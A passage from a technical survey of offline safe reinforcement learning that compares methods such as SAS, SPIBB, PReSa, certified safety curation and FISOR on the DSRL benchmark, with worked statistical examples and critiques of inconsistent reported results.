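| with the highest-energy prompt | 0.375 | 1.165 | 88.1% |
| with SAS | 0.401 | 1.033 | 87.2% |
| Cost-conditioned transformer | 0.389 | 1.18 | not reported |
| with SAS | 0.392 | 0.895 | not reported |

For the cost-blind transformer, SAS lowered the average cost by about 17% and raised the reward slightly. Cost fell on eleven of the twelve tasks, though a third of the total reduction came from one of them. The transformer behaves the same way whatever the cost limit, so the averages correspond to a drop from about 43 to about 35 per episode. The lower figure meets limits of 40 and 80 but not 20.

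A random prompt also produced more than half of the cost reduction. Even deliberately choosing the least familiar rollout lowered cost somewhat. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving the transformer some imagined history, and a smaller part from choosing a high-density one.

The share of episodes with a violation hardly changed. On one button-pressing task, it rose from 95% to 100% even though average cost fell from 1.05 to 0.84. SAS made violations less frequent within an episode, which can be enough to meet a budget, but nearly nine in ten episodes still contained at least one.

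The cost-conditioned transformer gained more from SAS. It met the average limit on nine of the twelve tasks with SAS and on three without it, although its cost on three of the nine was 0.98. SAS raised its cost on three of the twelve. On eight other tasks, from the Bullet-Safety-Gym suite, SAS cut average cost from 1.04 to 0.37 but also halved reward, from 0.68 to 0.34.

Han and colleagues describe no deliberate change between the logged environment and the test environment in these experiments, so the results give little evidence about how well the method handles the unforeseen changes that motivate it.

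### Why density worked, and where it did not

Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to the logs, in which "expert demonstrations naturally concentrate in safe regions", so states in dense regions of the data mostly have low cost. The limitations they name are that the method relies on density instead of explicit cost constraints and that the rollouts take extra computing time. They also say that the safety guarantees depend on the log's coverage. The second car log shows that coverage is only part of the problem.

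The paper's results allow a rough test of this explanation, because a policy cloned from the whole log shows approximately how safe the logged behaviour was. On the twelve tasks above, the clone's median cost was 1.0 times the limit, and the cost-blind transformer with SAS met the limit on five. On the paper's other twelve tasks (the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and four in which the robot moves in circles), the clone's median cost was about 4.1 times the limit. The cost-blind transformer with SAS exceeded the limit on all twelve of these tasks, while the cost-conditioned one with SAS stayed within it on all twelve.

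This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAS, because the paper gives no results for the cost-blind transformer without SAS on those tasks. It still fits the premise, because where the typical logged behaviour was unsafe, density was not enough and the controller needed cost labels.

A designer who wants to use density can check the premise by picking logged moments at random from the region above the threshold and looking at what happened next. Each moment must be followed for at least as long as an unavoidable violation could take to appear. For the car at 20 m/s, that is about four seconds, because a driver who brakes fully but just too late crosses the 2 m line only when the car has almost stopped. If 300 independent moments are all harmless, the true share of harmful ones is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This check takes far less work than labelling the log, but a person still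 has to supply the safety information. The 1% bound also applies only to how the logged drivers behaved from those states, not to how the new controller would behave.

### Safe policy improvement

Another group of methods also starts from the behaviour policy but doesn't assume that it was safe. In safe policy improvement, "safe" means that the new policy is probably no worse than the behaviour policy. The guarantee has the form

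J(π) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where J is expected return and ζ is the permitted loss. The log must contain rewards, and harm counts only as far as the reward includes it.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses one part of the log to propose a policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence limit on its return. The new policy replaces the old one only if that limit is high enough. In 2019, Romain Laroche and colleagues published SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which decides separately for each action in each state whether its probability may change. If the log contains a state-action pair fewer than N times, SPIBB keeps the behaviour policy's probability for that action and optimises only the others.

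SPIBB has to know the behaviour policy, and nobody can write down the probabilities with which a doctor chooses treatments. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst results deteriorate when it has to estimate them. Their own method changes an action only at a decision point, a state in which some action meets two conditions:

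- The log contains the action in that state at least N times.
- Its average return, when the logged people carried on as usual afterwards, is at least as high as the state's overall average.

The method returns "defer" everywhere else, leaving the decision to the person or controller who produced the log. It also plans across several decision points when the set of states is finite. For continuous states, it counts similar situations within a chosen radius and improves one decision at a time.

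In one example from Sharma and colleagues, an action leads to many different good states, each of which appears only a few times in the log. A method that penalises rare states, such as a density check, avoids the action. Sharma and colleagues instead average the returns of all the episodes that include it, so the rarity of each later state doesn't matter if there are enough of those episodes.

The method could learn to brake from the careful minority in the reckless log, provided that the reward includes a large penalty for crashing. At 102 m and 20 m/s, ten of the 100 drivers brake, and the rest carry on and later crash. Braking has the better average return, but ten examples are too few when N = 50, so the method keeps to the drivers' behaviour. The crash rate stays at 90%, which satisfies the guarantee. With 1,000 drivers in the same proportions, 100 brake there, and the method chooses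 braking. If the reward measured only speed, the method would choose to carry on, and every car would crash.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For a finite set of states, Sharma and colleagues prove the guarantee with a permitted loss of

ζ = V_max/(1 − γ) · √(log(C/δ)/N).

V_max is the largest possible return, and C is the number of state-action pairs that appear at least N times in the log. The corresponding SPIBB bound depends on the total numbers of states and actions instead of C. With 100 states, 4 actions, C = 100 and δ = 5%, the SPIBB bound's main term is about 18 times as large, so SPIBB would need about 330 times as many observations for the same permitted loss.

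Even the tighter bound requires a lot of data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. With N = 50, C = 100 and δ = 5%, the permitted loss is 39, so the bound guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to a tenth of the maximum return, the log must contain every eligible action about 76,000 times in its state. With γ = 0.99, it must contain each one about 7.6 million times. With continuous states, the permitted loss also increases by three times the largest error from treating nearby states as equivalent.

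Researchers choose N by experiment. In a simulated grid with 100 states, Sharma and colleagues generated logs from an expert that acted well except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. They measured safety as the average result in the worst 5% of 500 repetitions, each with a new log. N = 20 worked well, and their method did better on this measure than SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy. Raising N further made the method safer but lowered its average return.

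Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The training log had 500 patient histories with about 29,000 transitions, and the actions were 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. With N = 50, the method deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated return exceeded that of the clinicians, but the estimate came from records, not from treating patients. They point out that a physician can quickly review so few proposed changes. An autonomous car could defer in this way only if the original driver were still at the wheel.

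## Using human judgements in place of cost labels

If density cannot separate the careful drivers from the reckless ones, someone has to say which behaviour was harmful. That person may not be able to write a cost function, just as a passenger can often tell that a stretch of driving was dangerous but could not give a formula that covers every speed, distance and bend. Several recent methods learn from such judgements. Methods that need less from the labeller have to rely on more assumptions about how safe and unsafe behaviour differ.

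### Safe or unsafe marks on short segments

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask the labeller to watch pairs of short segments from the log, mark each segment as safe or unsafe, and say which of the two shows better performance on the task. Their method, PReSa, trains a policy whose action probabilities separate the safe segments from the unsafe ones, without turning the labels into a cost function.

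PReSa first clones the log to get a reference policy π_ref. It then scores each segment σ by

ψ(σ) = β Σ log[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

which is high if the new policy π is more likely than the reference to take the actions in that segment. If z is the average score and y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the policy's probability of classifying the segment correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−y(ψ − z))). Training fits the labeller's preferences about the task while keeping the average of this probability above a set level, 0.95 in some tests. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims. To reach 0.95, a safe segment must score about 2.9 above average. With β = 1 and 64 steps per segment, raising the probability of each action by about 5% more than average is enough.

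The mark does not show which of the 64 actions was at fault, so training makes all of them less likely. If a car drives well for 60 steps and crosses the 2 m line in the last four, the 60 good actions also become less likely, and their probability rises again only if they also appear in safe segments. But a person can judge more than the present state. A clip that ends at 30 m and 20 m/s contains no violation, but a labeller may mark it unsafe after seeing that the car can no longer stop.

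In most of the tests, Gong and colleagues computed the marks from recorded costs, scaling the budget to each segment's length. With a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment is allowed one violation. PReSa's average cost was within the limit on 31 of 38 benchmark tasks. BC-Safe, which clones the episodes within budget, also met the limit on 31. A two-stage alternative, which learned reward and cost models and then trained a Constrained Decision Transformer on them, met it on 12. PReSa used 10,000 pairs of segments. On eight robot tasks, its average cost was 0.84 times the limit with 2,000 pairs but 1.09 times with 500.

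Gong and colleagues also prove that a policy's average classification score on N labelled segments is close to its score on new ones, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof applies only if the new segments come from the same distribution as the log, and the trained policy produces segments from a different distribution. It therefore does not support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the data will very probably stay safe in use.

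### Sets of behaviour to avoid

Collecting examples of what to avoid, such as recordings of trips that drew complaints, may be easier than marking thousands of segments. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from such non-preferred trajectories and from other demonstrations, without per-step costs or rewards. It trains a cost model to estimate the likelihood of non-preferred behaviour.

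Suppose swerving makes up 1% of the steps in the non-preferred set and 0.1% in an equally large ordinary set. A swerve then has a 91% chance of coming from the non-preferred set, while cruising has a 50% chance if it is equally common in both. This estimate identifies harm only if harmful behaviour is the only difference between the two sets. If most of the complaints came from night trips, driving in the dark would also look harmful.

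*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), an earlier method from the same researchers, uses multiple instance learning, which infers labels for single items from labels on groups. In the standard version, a group is positive if at least one of its items is positive. A non-preferred trip therefore needs to contain only one risky moment, and the learner looks for state-action pairs that appear in non-preferred trips but not in the others.

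*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports that OSIL applies its learned cost as a penalty during cloning, while PREFINE, another 2026 method, uses preferences to fine-tune implicit models of reward and cost. Preferences alone cannot determine the absolute level of a cost. Adding 1 to the cost of every step does not change which of two equally long clips is safer, but it adds 1,000 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode. Preferences can therefore rank behaviour by safety, but someone still has to set the threshold for acceptable behaviour.

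### A few labels, or none

A reviewer may have time to label only a small part of a log. Tabbara and Sibai describe a method by Yu and colleagues that learns a barrier function from a mix of labelled and unlabelled trajectories. The method first labels the remaining trajectories using cost-sensitive classification, which gives different weights to the two kinds of mistake. If labelling an unsafe trajectory as safe is nine times as bad as the reverse, for example, the classifier should label a trajectory as safe only if its chance of being unsafe is below 10%. The reviewer's labelled examples have to include every kind of danger in the log, because the barrier function is learned from the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones.

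Inverse constraint learning uses demonstrations without labels. It assumes that the demonstrators were pursuing a known reward and looks for a constraint that explains why they gave some of it up. If drivers want to go fast but all start to brake 82 m from the wall, something ahead must be off limits to them. A rule to stay 2 m from the wall would explain this, and so would a rule to stay 1 m away combined with a dislike of hard braking. The designer can identify the constraint only to the extent that they know what else the drivers wanted. An offline learner also has to estimate how much reward the drivers could have gained by driving on, although no one in the log did so.

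### Certified safety curation

Haroon and Fleming ask for two kinds of judgement: which of two short clips is safer, and whether an episode went over budget. They need the second for only 200 episodes. Their method uses these judgements to select training data, and works in four steps:

1. A network learns a value V(s) for each state from the comparisons. The modelled probability that the first clip is safer rises with the sum of V over its states minus the sum over the second clip's states. The main experiments use clips of 30 steps.
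2. Each trajectory in the log gets the average of V over its states as its score.
3. A statistical test on the 200 labelled episodes chooses the lowest score that a trajectory may have and still enter the training set.
4. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the selected trajectories.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of comparisons. One appendix mentions 1,000 training pairs, and another implies 200.

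The comparisons do not determine the values of individual states. If two states always appear together in the clips, raising V by 1 in one and lowering it by 1 in the other leaves every sum unchanged. Averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of this uncertainty, so the method uses V only to rank whole trajectories.

The designer draws the 200 trajectories for the audit at random from the whole log. The procedure first tests the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores, then larger selections, up to 70%. A selection passes if so few of its audited trajectories are unsafe, meaning over budget, that the unsafe share of the whole selection is very unlikely to exceed α. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.

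Suppose that a log has 2,000 trajectories, the selection is the best-scoring 1,000, and 100 of the 200 audited trajectories fall into it. With α = 0.25, the selection violates the target if it contains at least 251 unsafe trajectories. If it contained exactly 251, a random 100 of its members would include about 25 of them. The test computes the probability of finding as few as were actually found, and the selection passes if this p-value is at most δ = 0.1:

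| Unsafe trajectories among the 100 audited | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.084 | pass |
| 20 | 0.131 | fail |

The selection therefore passes only if at most 19 of the 100 audited trajectories are unsafe. A share of 20% is below the 25% target, but not far enough below it to pass with a sample of 100. The first test is harder to pass because only about 30 of the 200 labels fall into the top 15%. At most four of those 30 may be unsafe.

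Because the tests run in a fixed order, the overall risk of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe stays at or below 10%, even though there are up to twelve tests with a 10% risk each. To certify any such selection, the procedure must pass the test on the earliest one in the sequence, and that test has at most a 10% chance of passing. The proof requires only random sampling and correct labels for the 200 episodes. If the scores are poor, the selections contain too many unsafe trajectories, and the procedure usually certifies none of them.

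After a refusal, the method still trains a policy. It estimates a cautious lower limit on the share of safe trajectories in the log, selects that share from the top of the ranking, and reports the selection as uncertified. If 60 of the 200 labelled episodes were safe, the limit would be about 26% at 90% confidence.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the training set, but not the cost of the policy trained on that set, because the policy can make mistakes of its own.

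The 10% risk is the chance that an audit both produces a certificate and gets it wrong, not the chance that a given certificate is wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the audit 2,000 times per trained value network. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, 65% of the audits led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, only 5% led to a certificate, and all of those were wrong. A designer therefore has to know how often the procedure would certify this log, and can estimate that from the same 200 labels. Dividing 10% by that rate gives an upper limit on the chance that a given certificate is wrong. The limit is about 15% on PointGoal1 and too high to be useful on PointGoal2.

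More labels help only if the log contains a set of trajectories with a low enough unsafe rate. On PointGoal1, the best-scoring trajectories are well below 25% unsafe, and about 360 labels would raise the chance of a certificate to 90%. On Hopper, even the best-scoring trajectories exceed the target unsafe rate, so more labels would not help.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on fifteen simulated robot tasks with budgets of 20 or 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within budget. Contrastive preference learning, which PReSa uses to fit preferences, was tested here without any safety marks.

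| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safety curation | Comparisons and 200 episode labels | 12 |
| BC-Safe | A label on every episode | 12 |
| Classifier used to select trajectories | 200 episode labels | 11 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | A cost on every transition | 5 |
| CPQ | A cost on every transition | 4 |
| Contrastive preference learning | Comparisons | 4 |
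| COptiDICE | A cost on every transition | 2 |

The Constrained Decision Transformer reached seven when Haroon and Fleming chose its safest cost target for each task. The methods that select whole trajectories did better with far less information, but they earned less reward. On PointGoal1, the curated clone earned a reward of 7.2, compared with 17.5 for a clone of the whole log and 10.4 for BC-Safe.

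The procedure issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks, and the other eight successes came from the uncertified fallback. Much of the safety therefore comes from cautious selection, whether or not the procedure issues a certificate.

The comparisons added little. A classifier trained only on the 200 episode labels kept 11 tasks within budget, one fewer than the full method. Training on all 200 labels leaves none for an audit, but Haroon and Fleming also tried training on 100 and auditing with the other 100. That version certified a selection in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the method with comparisons. A designer who can get episode labels may not need comparisons.

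Costs stayed over budget on three tasks, PointButton2, PointCircle2 and Swimmer. BC-Safe also failed on all three, with a cost of 37 on Swimmer, although its training set contained no episode over budget. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% target, but the clone's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. This selection came from the fallback, although the paper once calls it certified. A larger selection from the same ranking gave a cost of about 15, so the smaller one probably left out data that the clone needed. The five training runs also varied widely.

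A clone can also meet the budget by doing very little. On DroneRun, one of five additional tasks, the curated clone had no violations but earned a reward of only 42, compared with 383 for a clone trained on the whole log.

Other learners can use a certified selection too. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on three certified selections for each of the four tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. On CarGoal1, retraining cut the cost from 37 to 7 but also the reward from 26 to 7.5. When the selections were certified at a looser target, α = 0.40, the same learner went over budget with at least one selection on every navigation task. It favors high-reward episodes, including some of the unsafe ones left in the selection. A plain clone averages over all the episodes and was less affected by the looser target.

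### Why reweighting single steps failed

A learner could keep the entire log and give more weight to the safer transitions instead of selecting whole trajectories. Haroon and Fleming tried this on nine of the tasks, replacing the learned value first with the exact cost of each step and then with the exact discounted future cost. The reweighted clones stayed within budget on two tasks with step costs and one with future costs, while the full curation method did so on eight. With exact step costs, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had a cost of 235 against a budget of 20.

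They explain the failure with a corridor in which the controller chooses a safe or a risky action at every step, and the state shows only how many steps have passed. Suppose a fifth of the log comes from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest from people who choose the safe action 70% of the time. At every step, 76% of the logged actions are safe. A clone learns each step separately, so it loses the expert's consistency and completes ten steps without a risky action only 6% of the time.

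Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the share of safe actions to 98.4%. The clone then completes ten steps safely 85% of the time and 100 steps 21% of the time, but almost never completes 1,000. A 99% chance of safely completing 1,000 steps would require a weight ratio of about 31,000. Keeping only the trajectories without a risky action leaves the expert's data and any other runs that were safe by chance, and a clone trained on those always acts safely.

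Giving risky actions no weight would also solve the corridor, where each violation occurs at the step that causes it. For the braking car, the cause comes seconds before the violation, so deleting the steps that incur cost would leave the late braking in the data. Reweighting can still work in some cases. Clones reweighted with the learned value instead of exact costs met the budget on seven of the nine tasks, though often with much less reward. On HalfCheetah, reward fell from 2,596 for a clone of the whole log to 544. On PointGoal1, a sharper weighting brought the cost down to 16 against a budget of 25 and earned more reward than the curated clone.

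### Simulated and real labellers

Haroon and Fleming generated every comparison and every audit label from the benchmark's own cost function, so they did not test the effect of human error. They did add artificial errors by reversing up to 30% of the comparisons. This made the rankings worse, but the rate of false certificates never exceeded 10%. The guarantee depends on the audit labels, which stayed correct throughout.

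Reviewers' mistakes can make an audit more likely to pass a selection with too many unsafe trajectories. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 selected trajectories are unsafe, but reviewers would miss a third of them. The selection then appears to be 20% unsafe, and an audit of 100 trajectories passes with a probability of about 45% rather than 10% or less. Such mistakes are likely because it is hard to judge by eye whether an episode meets its budget. With a budget of 25, for example, a reviewer has to distinguish an episode with 25 violating steps out of 1,000 from one with 26.

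PReSa also depends on correct marks. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of its safety marks at random, cost rose above the limit on two of the four tasks they tested. Human mistakes may be less random, for instance if labellers consistently overlook the same kind of danger.

Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment with human labellers on two simulated driving tasks (crossing an intersection and making a U-turn). The labellers gave their safety marks and task preferences in separate sessions so that one judgement would not influence the other. In a third session, they gave a general preference that combined both concerns. Human evaluators then judged ten trajectories per method over three training runs, without knowing which method produced each one.

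| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe on the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PReSa | 87% | 83% |
| Policy trained on general preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Learned reward and cost models | 70% | 55% |

Asking about safety separately seems to help, but the samples are small. If each figure comes from thirty trajectories, the difference between 87% and 80% is only two trajectories. Evaluators still judged about one in seven PReSa trajectories unsafe. These tasks had no true cost function to compare with, so the results would not show a danger that both the labellers and the evaluators overlooked.

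## Checking a policy and comparing the sources

A controller can cause harm because it fails to follow its safety information or because that information was wrong or incomplete. Benchmark scores detect only the first problem, since the cost function that labels the log also scores the finished policy. If the braking car's cost function leaves out cyclists, a policy that hits them can still get a perfect score. A designer can use benchmarks to compare methods, but needs separate checks on their own log to judge the safety information.

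### The DSRL benchmark

Many of the results in earlier sections come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of 38 logs with about 75,000 episodes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), who also developed the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), describe it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The logs come from three simulators:

| Simulator | Logs | Tasks | What incurs a cost |
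|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing boxes, circling, running | Touching hazards, leaving a permitted area, speeding |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Running along a corridor, circling | Crossing a boundary, speeding |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Driving on three kinds of road in three traffic densities | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding |

Liu and colleagues trained several online safe learning algorithms under changing cost limits and recorded the episodes. They kept the policies fairly random so that the logs would contain varied behaviour. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver drove. They then plotted each episode's total reward against its total cost and thinned out the episodes in the crowded parts of the plot.

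A log from a real plant would differ from DSRL's data, because operators would rarely act at random and many episodes would be alike. In DSRL, the proportions of careful and reckless episodes depend on the training limits and the thinning. These proportions matter for any method that assumes frequent behaviour is safe.

The benchmark rescales both reward and cost. Normalised reward is (R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), where R is the policy's episode reward, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task. It is negative if the policy earns less reward than every recorded episode. Normalised cost is the episode's cost divided by the budget, so a policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

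The usual budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Each published figure is an average over three budgets and three training runs, with 20 episodes for each combination. This average can hide a failure at the strictest budget. For example, a policy with a constant cost of 30 has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the three Safety-Gymnasium budgets. It counts as safe because the average, 0.875, is below 1.

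### Baselines on all 38 tasks

The table gives results for six of the methods Liu and colleagues tested. BCQ-Lag combines an offline Q-learning method with a Lagrange multiplier on cost.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
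| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Clone of the whole log | 7 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

BC-Safe needs only one label per episode, yet it stayed within budget most often. CDT earned more reward in every simulator but went over budget on 17 tasks. CPQ stayed within budget on 20 tasks, including all nine driving tasks, where its reward was negative. On one button-pressing task, however, its cost was 12.5 times the budget. Liu and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to errors in estimated cost, which can make a policy either too cautious or too risky.

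The design of the task also affects the result. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical circling tasks, but CDT's cost for the car was 1.73 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer episodes and shorter time steps in Safety-Gymnasium make the task harder. Safety-Gymnasium's goal, button and push tasks also start from random layouts, so some episodes have a low cost only because the path to the goal was clear.

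Among the later methods tested on the same 38 logs, PReSa matched BC-Safe. The relabelling method of Su and colleagues (35 tasks) and Brahmanage and Kumar's safe sets (all 38) did better than BC-Safe.

### Learned safe sets under stricter limits

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 of the tasks, with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. FISOR was the only method that met the limit on every task. CPQ met it on 13, CDT on 8, and a policy cloned from the whole log on none. With a tenth of the data, FISOR's cost rose slightly but stayed within the limit, while the competing methods exceeded it. FISOR's reward was 0.06 or less on four tasks, so it was safe there but did little of the task. The comparison also left out BC-Safe, which had met the cost limit most often among the benchmark's baselines.

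Wang and Zhang tested Monotone Viability Learning on the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks with a limit of 10. One of their six baselines, GSCO, uses a flow model to restrict how far the policy shifts from the logged behaviour.

| Method | Tasks within limit | Bullet: reward | Bullet: cost | MetaDrive: reward | MetaDrive: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
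| GSCO | 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| CPQ | 13 | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| CDT | 6 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| BCQ-Lag | 2 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |

Monotone Viability Learning earned more reward than FISOR on 16 of the 17 tasks. Part of its advantage comes from its starting policy, which is cloned from the highest-reward fifth of the episodes with a cost of at most 10. On the Bullet tasks, this clone alone earned more reward than the full method, at an average cost close to the limit. Checking its actions against the learned set reduced the cost. Wang and Zhang also tested a variant that always executes the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost. It earned much less reward than the clone and still had a higher cost than the full method.

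Some of the baseline figures are doubtful. Four of the CPQ results with costs above 1 match those in FISOR's paper to two decimal places, although that paper divides cost by 5 on these tasks. If Wang and Zhang copied the figures, they should have halved the costs to fit a limit of 10, and CPQ would then pass on one more task.

FISOR's results also changed between papers. On easy roads with dense traffic, its cost was about 1.3 per episode in the original paper and 12.6 in Wang and Zhang's. FISOR does not use the cost limit in training, so the papers' different limits cannot explain the tenfold increase.

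### SAS against FISOR

Han and colleagues test CDT with SAS, their method for prompting a trained transformer, against FISOR on 14 tasks. They conclude that SAS generally earns more reward and that FISOR has lower costs. In their table, FISOR's cost is lower on 13 tasks, but SAS earns more reward on only seven.

Six of the 14 rows are for a robot called Point, for which FISOR's paper reports no results. The rows for PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 both list FISOR's reward as 0.30 and its cost as 0.35, which are its averages over all the Safety-Gymnasium tasks in its paper. PointButton1 and PointButton2 both have its figures for CarButton2 (0.01 and 0.58), and PointPush1 has those for CarGoal1 (0.49 and 0.83). Five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so these rows are probably transcription errors and should not count as evidence. The other eight rows, all from Bullet-Safety-Gym, agree with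 FISOR's paper. On those eight tasks, FISOR always has the lower cost, and SAS has the higher reward on only three.

Both papers also report results for six tasks with a Car robot, which allow a better comparison. FISOR's costs are relative to a limit of 10, and the SAS costs are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. The last two columns convert them to cost per episode, assuming the SAS policy has the same cost at all three limits. If its cost rises with the limit, its true average is higher than shown.

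| Task | Reward: SAS | Reward: FISOR | Normalised cost: SAS | Normalised cost: FISOR | Cost per episode: SAS | Cost per episode: FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 31 | 8 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 34 | 3 |
| CarPush1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 17 | 3 |
| CarPush2 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 26 | 9 |
| CarButton1 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 34 | 3 |
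| CarButton2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.58 | 38 | 6 |

SAS earns more reward than FISOR on all six tasks, but FISOR's cost is roughly a third of SAS's or less. On CarPush2, SAS would rank as safer by normalised cost, although its cost per episode is about three times FISOR's.

The main results table of Han and colleagues probably contains another error. It lists a cost of 10.5 on PointButton1 for the policy cloned from the whole log, while the benchmark paper lists 1.05. The clone's other eleven costs are the same in both papers. Using 1.05 instead lowers the clone's average cost from 1.85 to 1.06, almost equal to the 1.03 of the cost-blind transformer with SAS. The transformer with SAS still earned more reward, 0.40 against the clone's 0.23.

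### Why the results do not give a ranking

The normalised cost of the same behaviour is about 3.4 times as high under FISOR's limits as under the benchmark's usual budgets. A policy cloned from the whole log does not depend on the budget, so its scores show the effect directly. Its normalised cost on the four-legged running task is 3.72 in the benchmark paper and 12.19 in the FISOR paper.

The choice of tasks also differs. Wang and Zhang tested no Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and Zheng and colleagues left out twelve of them, including CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, on which every baseline in the benchmark paper went over budget.

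Some methods pass by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. On the task AntCircle, BC-Safe passes with an average cost of 0.96 against a limit of 1, but the standard deviation across episodes is 2.67. Even if all 180 episodes were independent, the standard error would be 0.2, so the true average could easily be above the limit. The real uncertainty is larger because episodes from the same training run share its flaws.

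Even the methods that aim for zero violations achieve that on only a minority of tasks. FISOR's average cost rounds to zero on seven of its 26 tasks, and Wang and Zhang report zero on five of 17. Each of those zeros is based on 60 episodes, so the true share of episodes with a violation could still be as high as 5%.

Researchers usually choose settings by running trained policies in the simulator. Liu and colleagues say they did so to test the methods at their best, and that tuning without such runs remains an open problem. Wang and Zhang chose their threshold, p_min = 0.1, after comparing the reward and cost of the resulting policies. FISOR used the same settings on all 26 tasks, which limits its reliance on simulator runs. A designer who has only a log cannot tune this way and has to estimate the cost of each candidate policy.

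### Estimating cost from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's cost from episodes that other people or controllers produced. Importance sampling does this by taking a weighted average of the episodes' recorded costs. Each episode's weight is the product, over its steps, of π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's.

The weights become extreme in long episodes. Suppose logged drivers chose at random between two actions at each of ten decisions, and the new policy always takes the first action. Only one logged episode in 1,024 would match the new policy, so a log of 2,000 episodes would contain about two matches. With 20 decisions, about one in a million would match. DSRL episodes are longer still, at 100 to 1,000 steps.

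The estimate is unreliable when the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is small, where w is an episode's weight. If this number is 2, the estimate is about as reliable as an average of two episodes, however large the log is. A designer who doesn't know π_β must also estimate its action probabilities, and the errors in those estimates multiply from step to step.

A cost critic avoids the product of ratios. The designer holds the finished policy fixed and trains Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's choice in s′. The policy's estimated discounted cost is the average of Q_c over logged starting states and the policy's first actions. If a′ never appears in the log, the critic has to extrapolate.

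The designer can first test the same procedure on the behaviour policy, whose cost is recorded in the log. If held-out episodes have an average discounted cost of 30 and the critic estimates 18, the critic is not accurate enough to assess a new policy. The designer can also train several critics from different random starts. If their estimates for a policy range from 12 to 45, the designer cannot tell whether it meets a budget of 20. Close agreement is less informative than a wide spread, because all the critics may make the same mistake where data are missing.

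Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated cost adds another error. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true cost of 24, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest estimate will be about 16.5 on average, well below a budget of 20. The designer should therefore estimate the chosen policy's cost again on episodes not used for training or selection.

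### Testing a learned set on held-out violations

A designer can test a learned safe set on recorded violations held out from training. The held-out data should consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring transitions are nearly identical. For each violation, the designer records how long beforehand the set first rejected a state. For a car that holds 20 m/s, a correct set rejects a state at least two seconds before the violation. If the set rejects states only one or two steps before each violation, it identifies violations but not the earlier states from which they are unavoidable.

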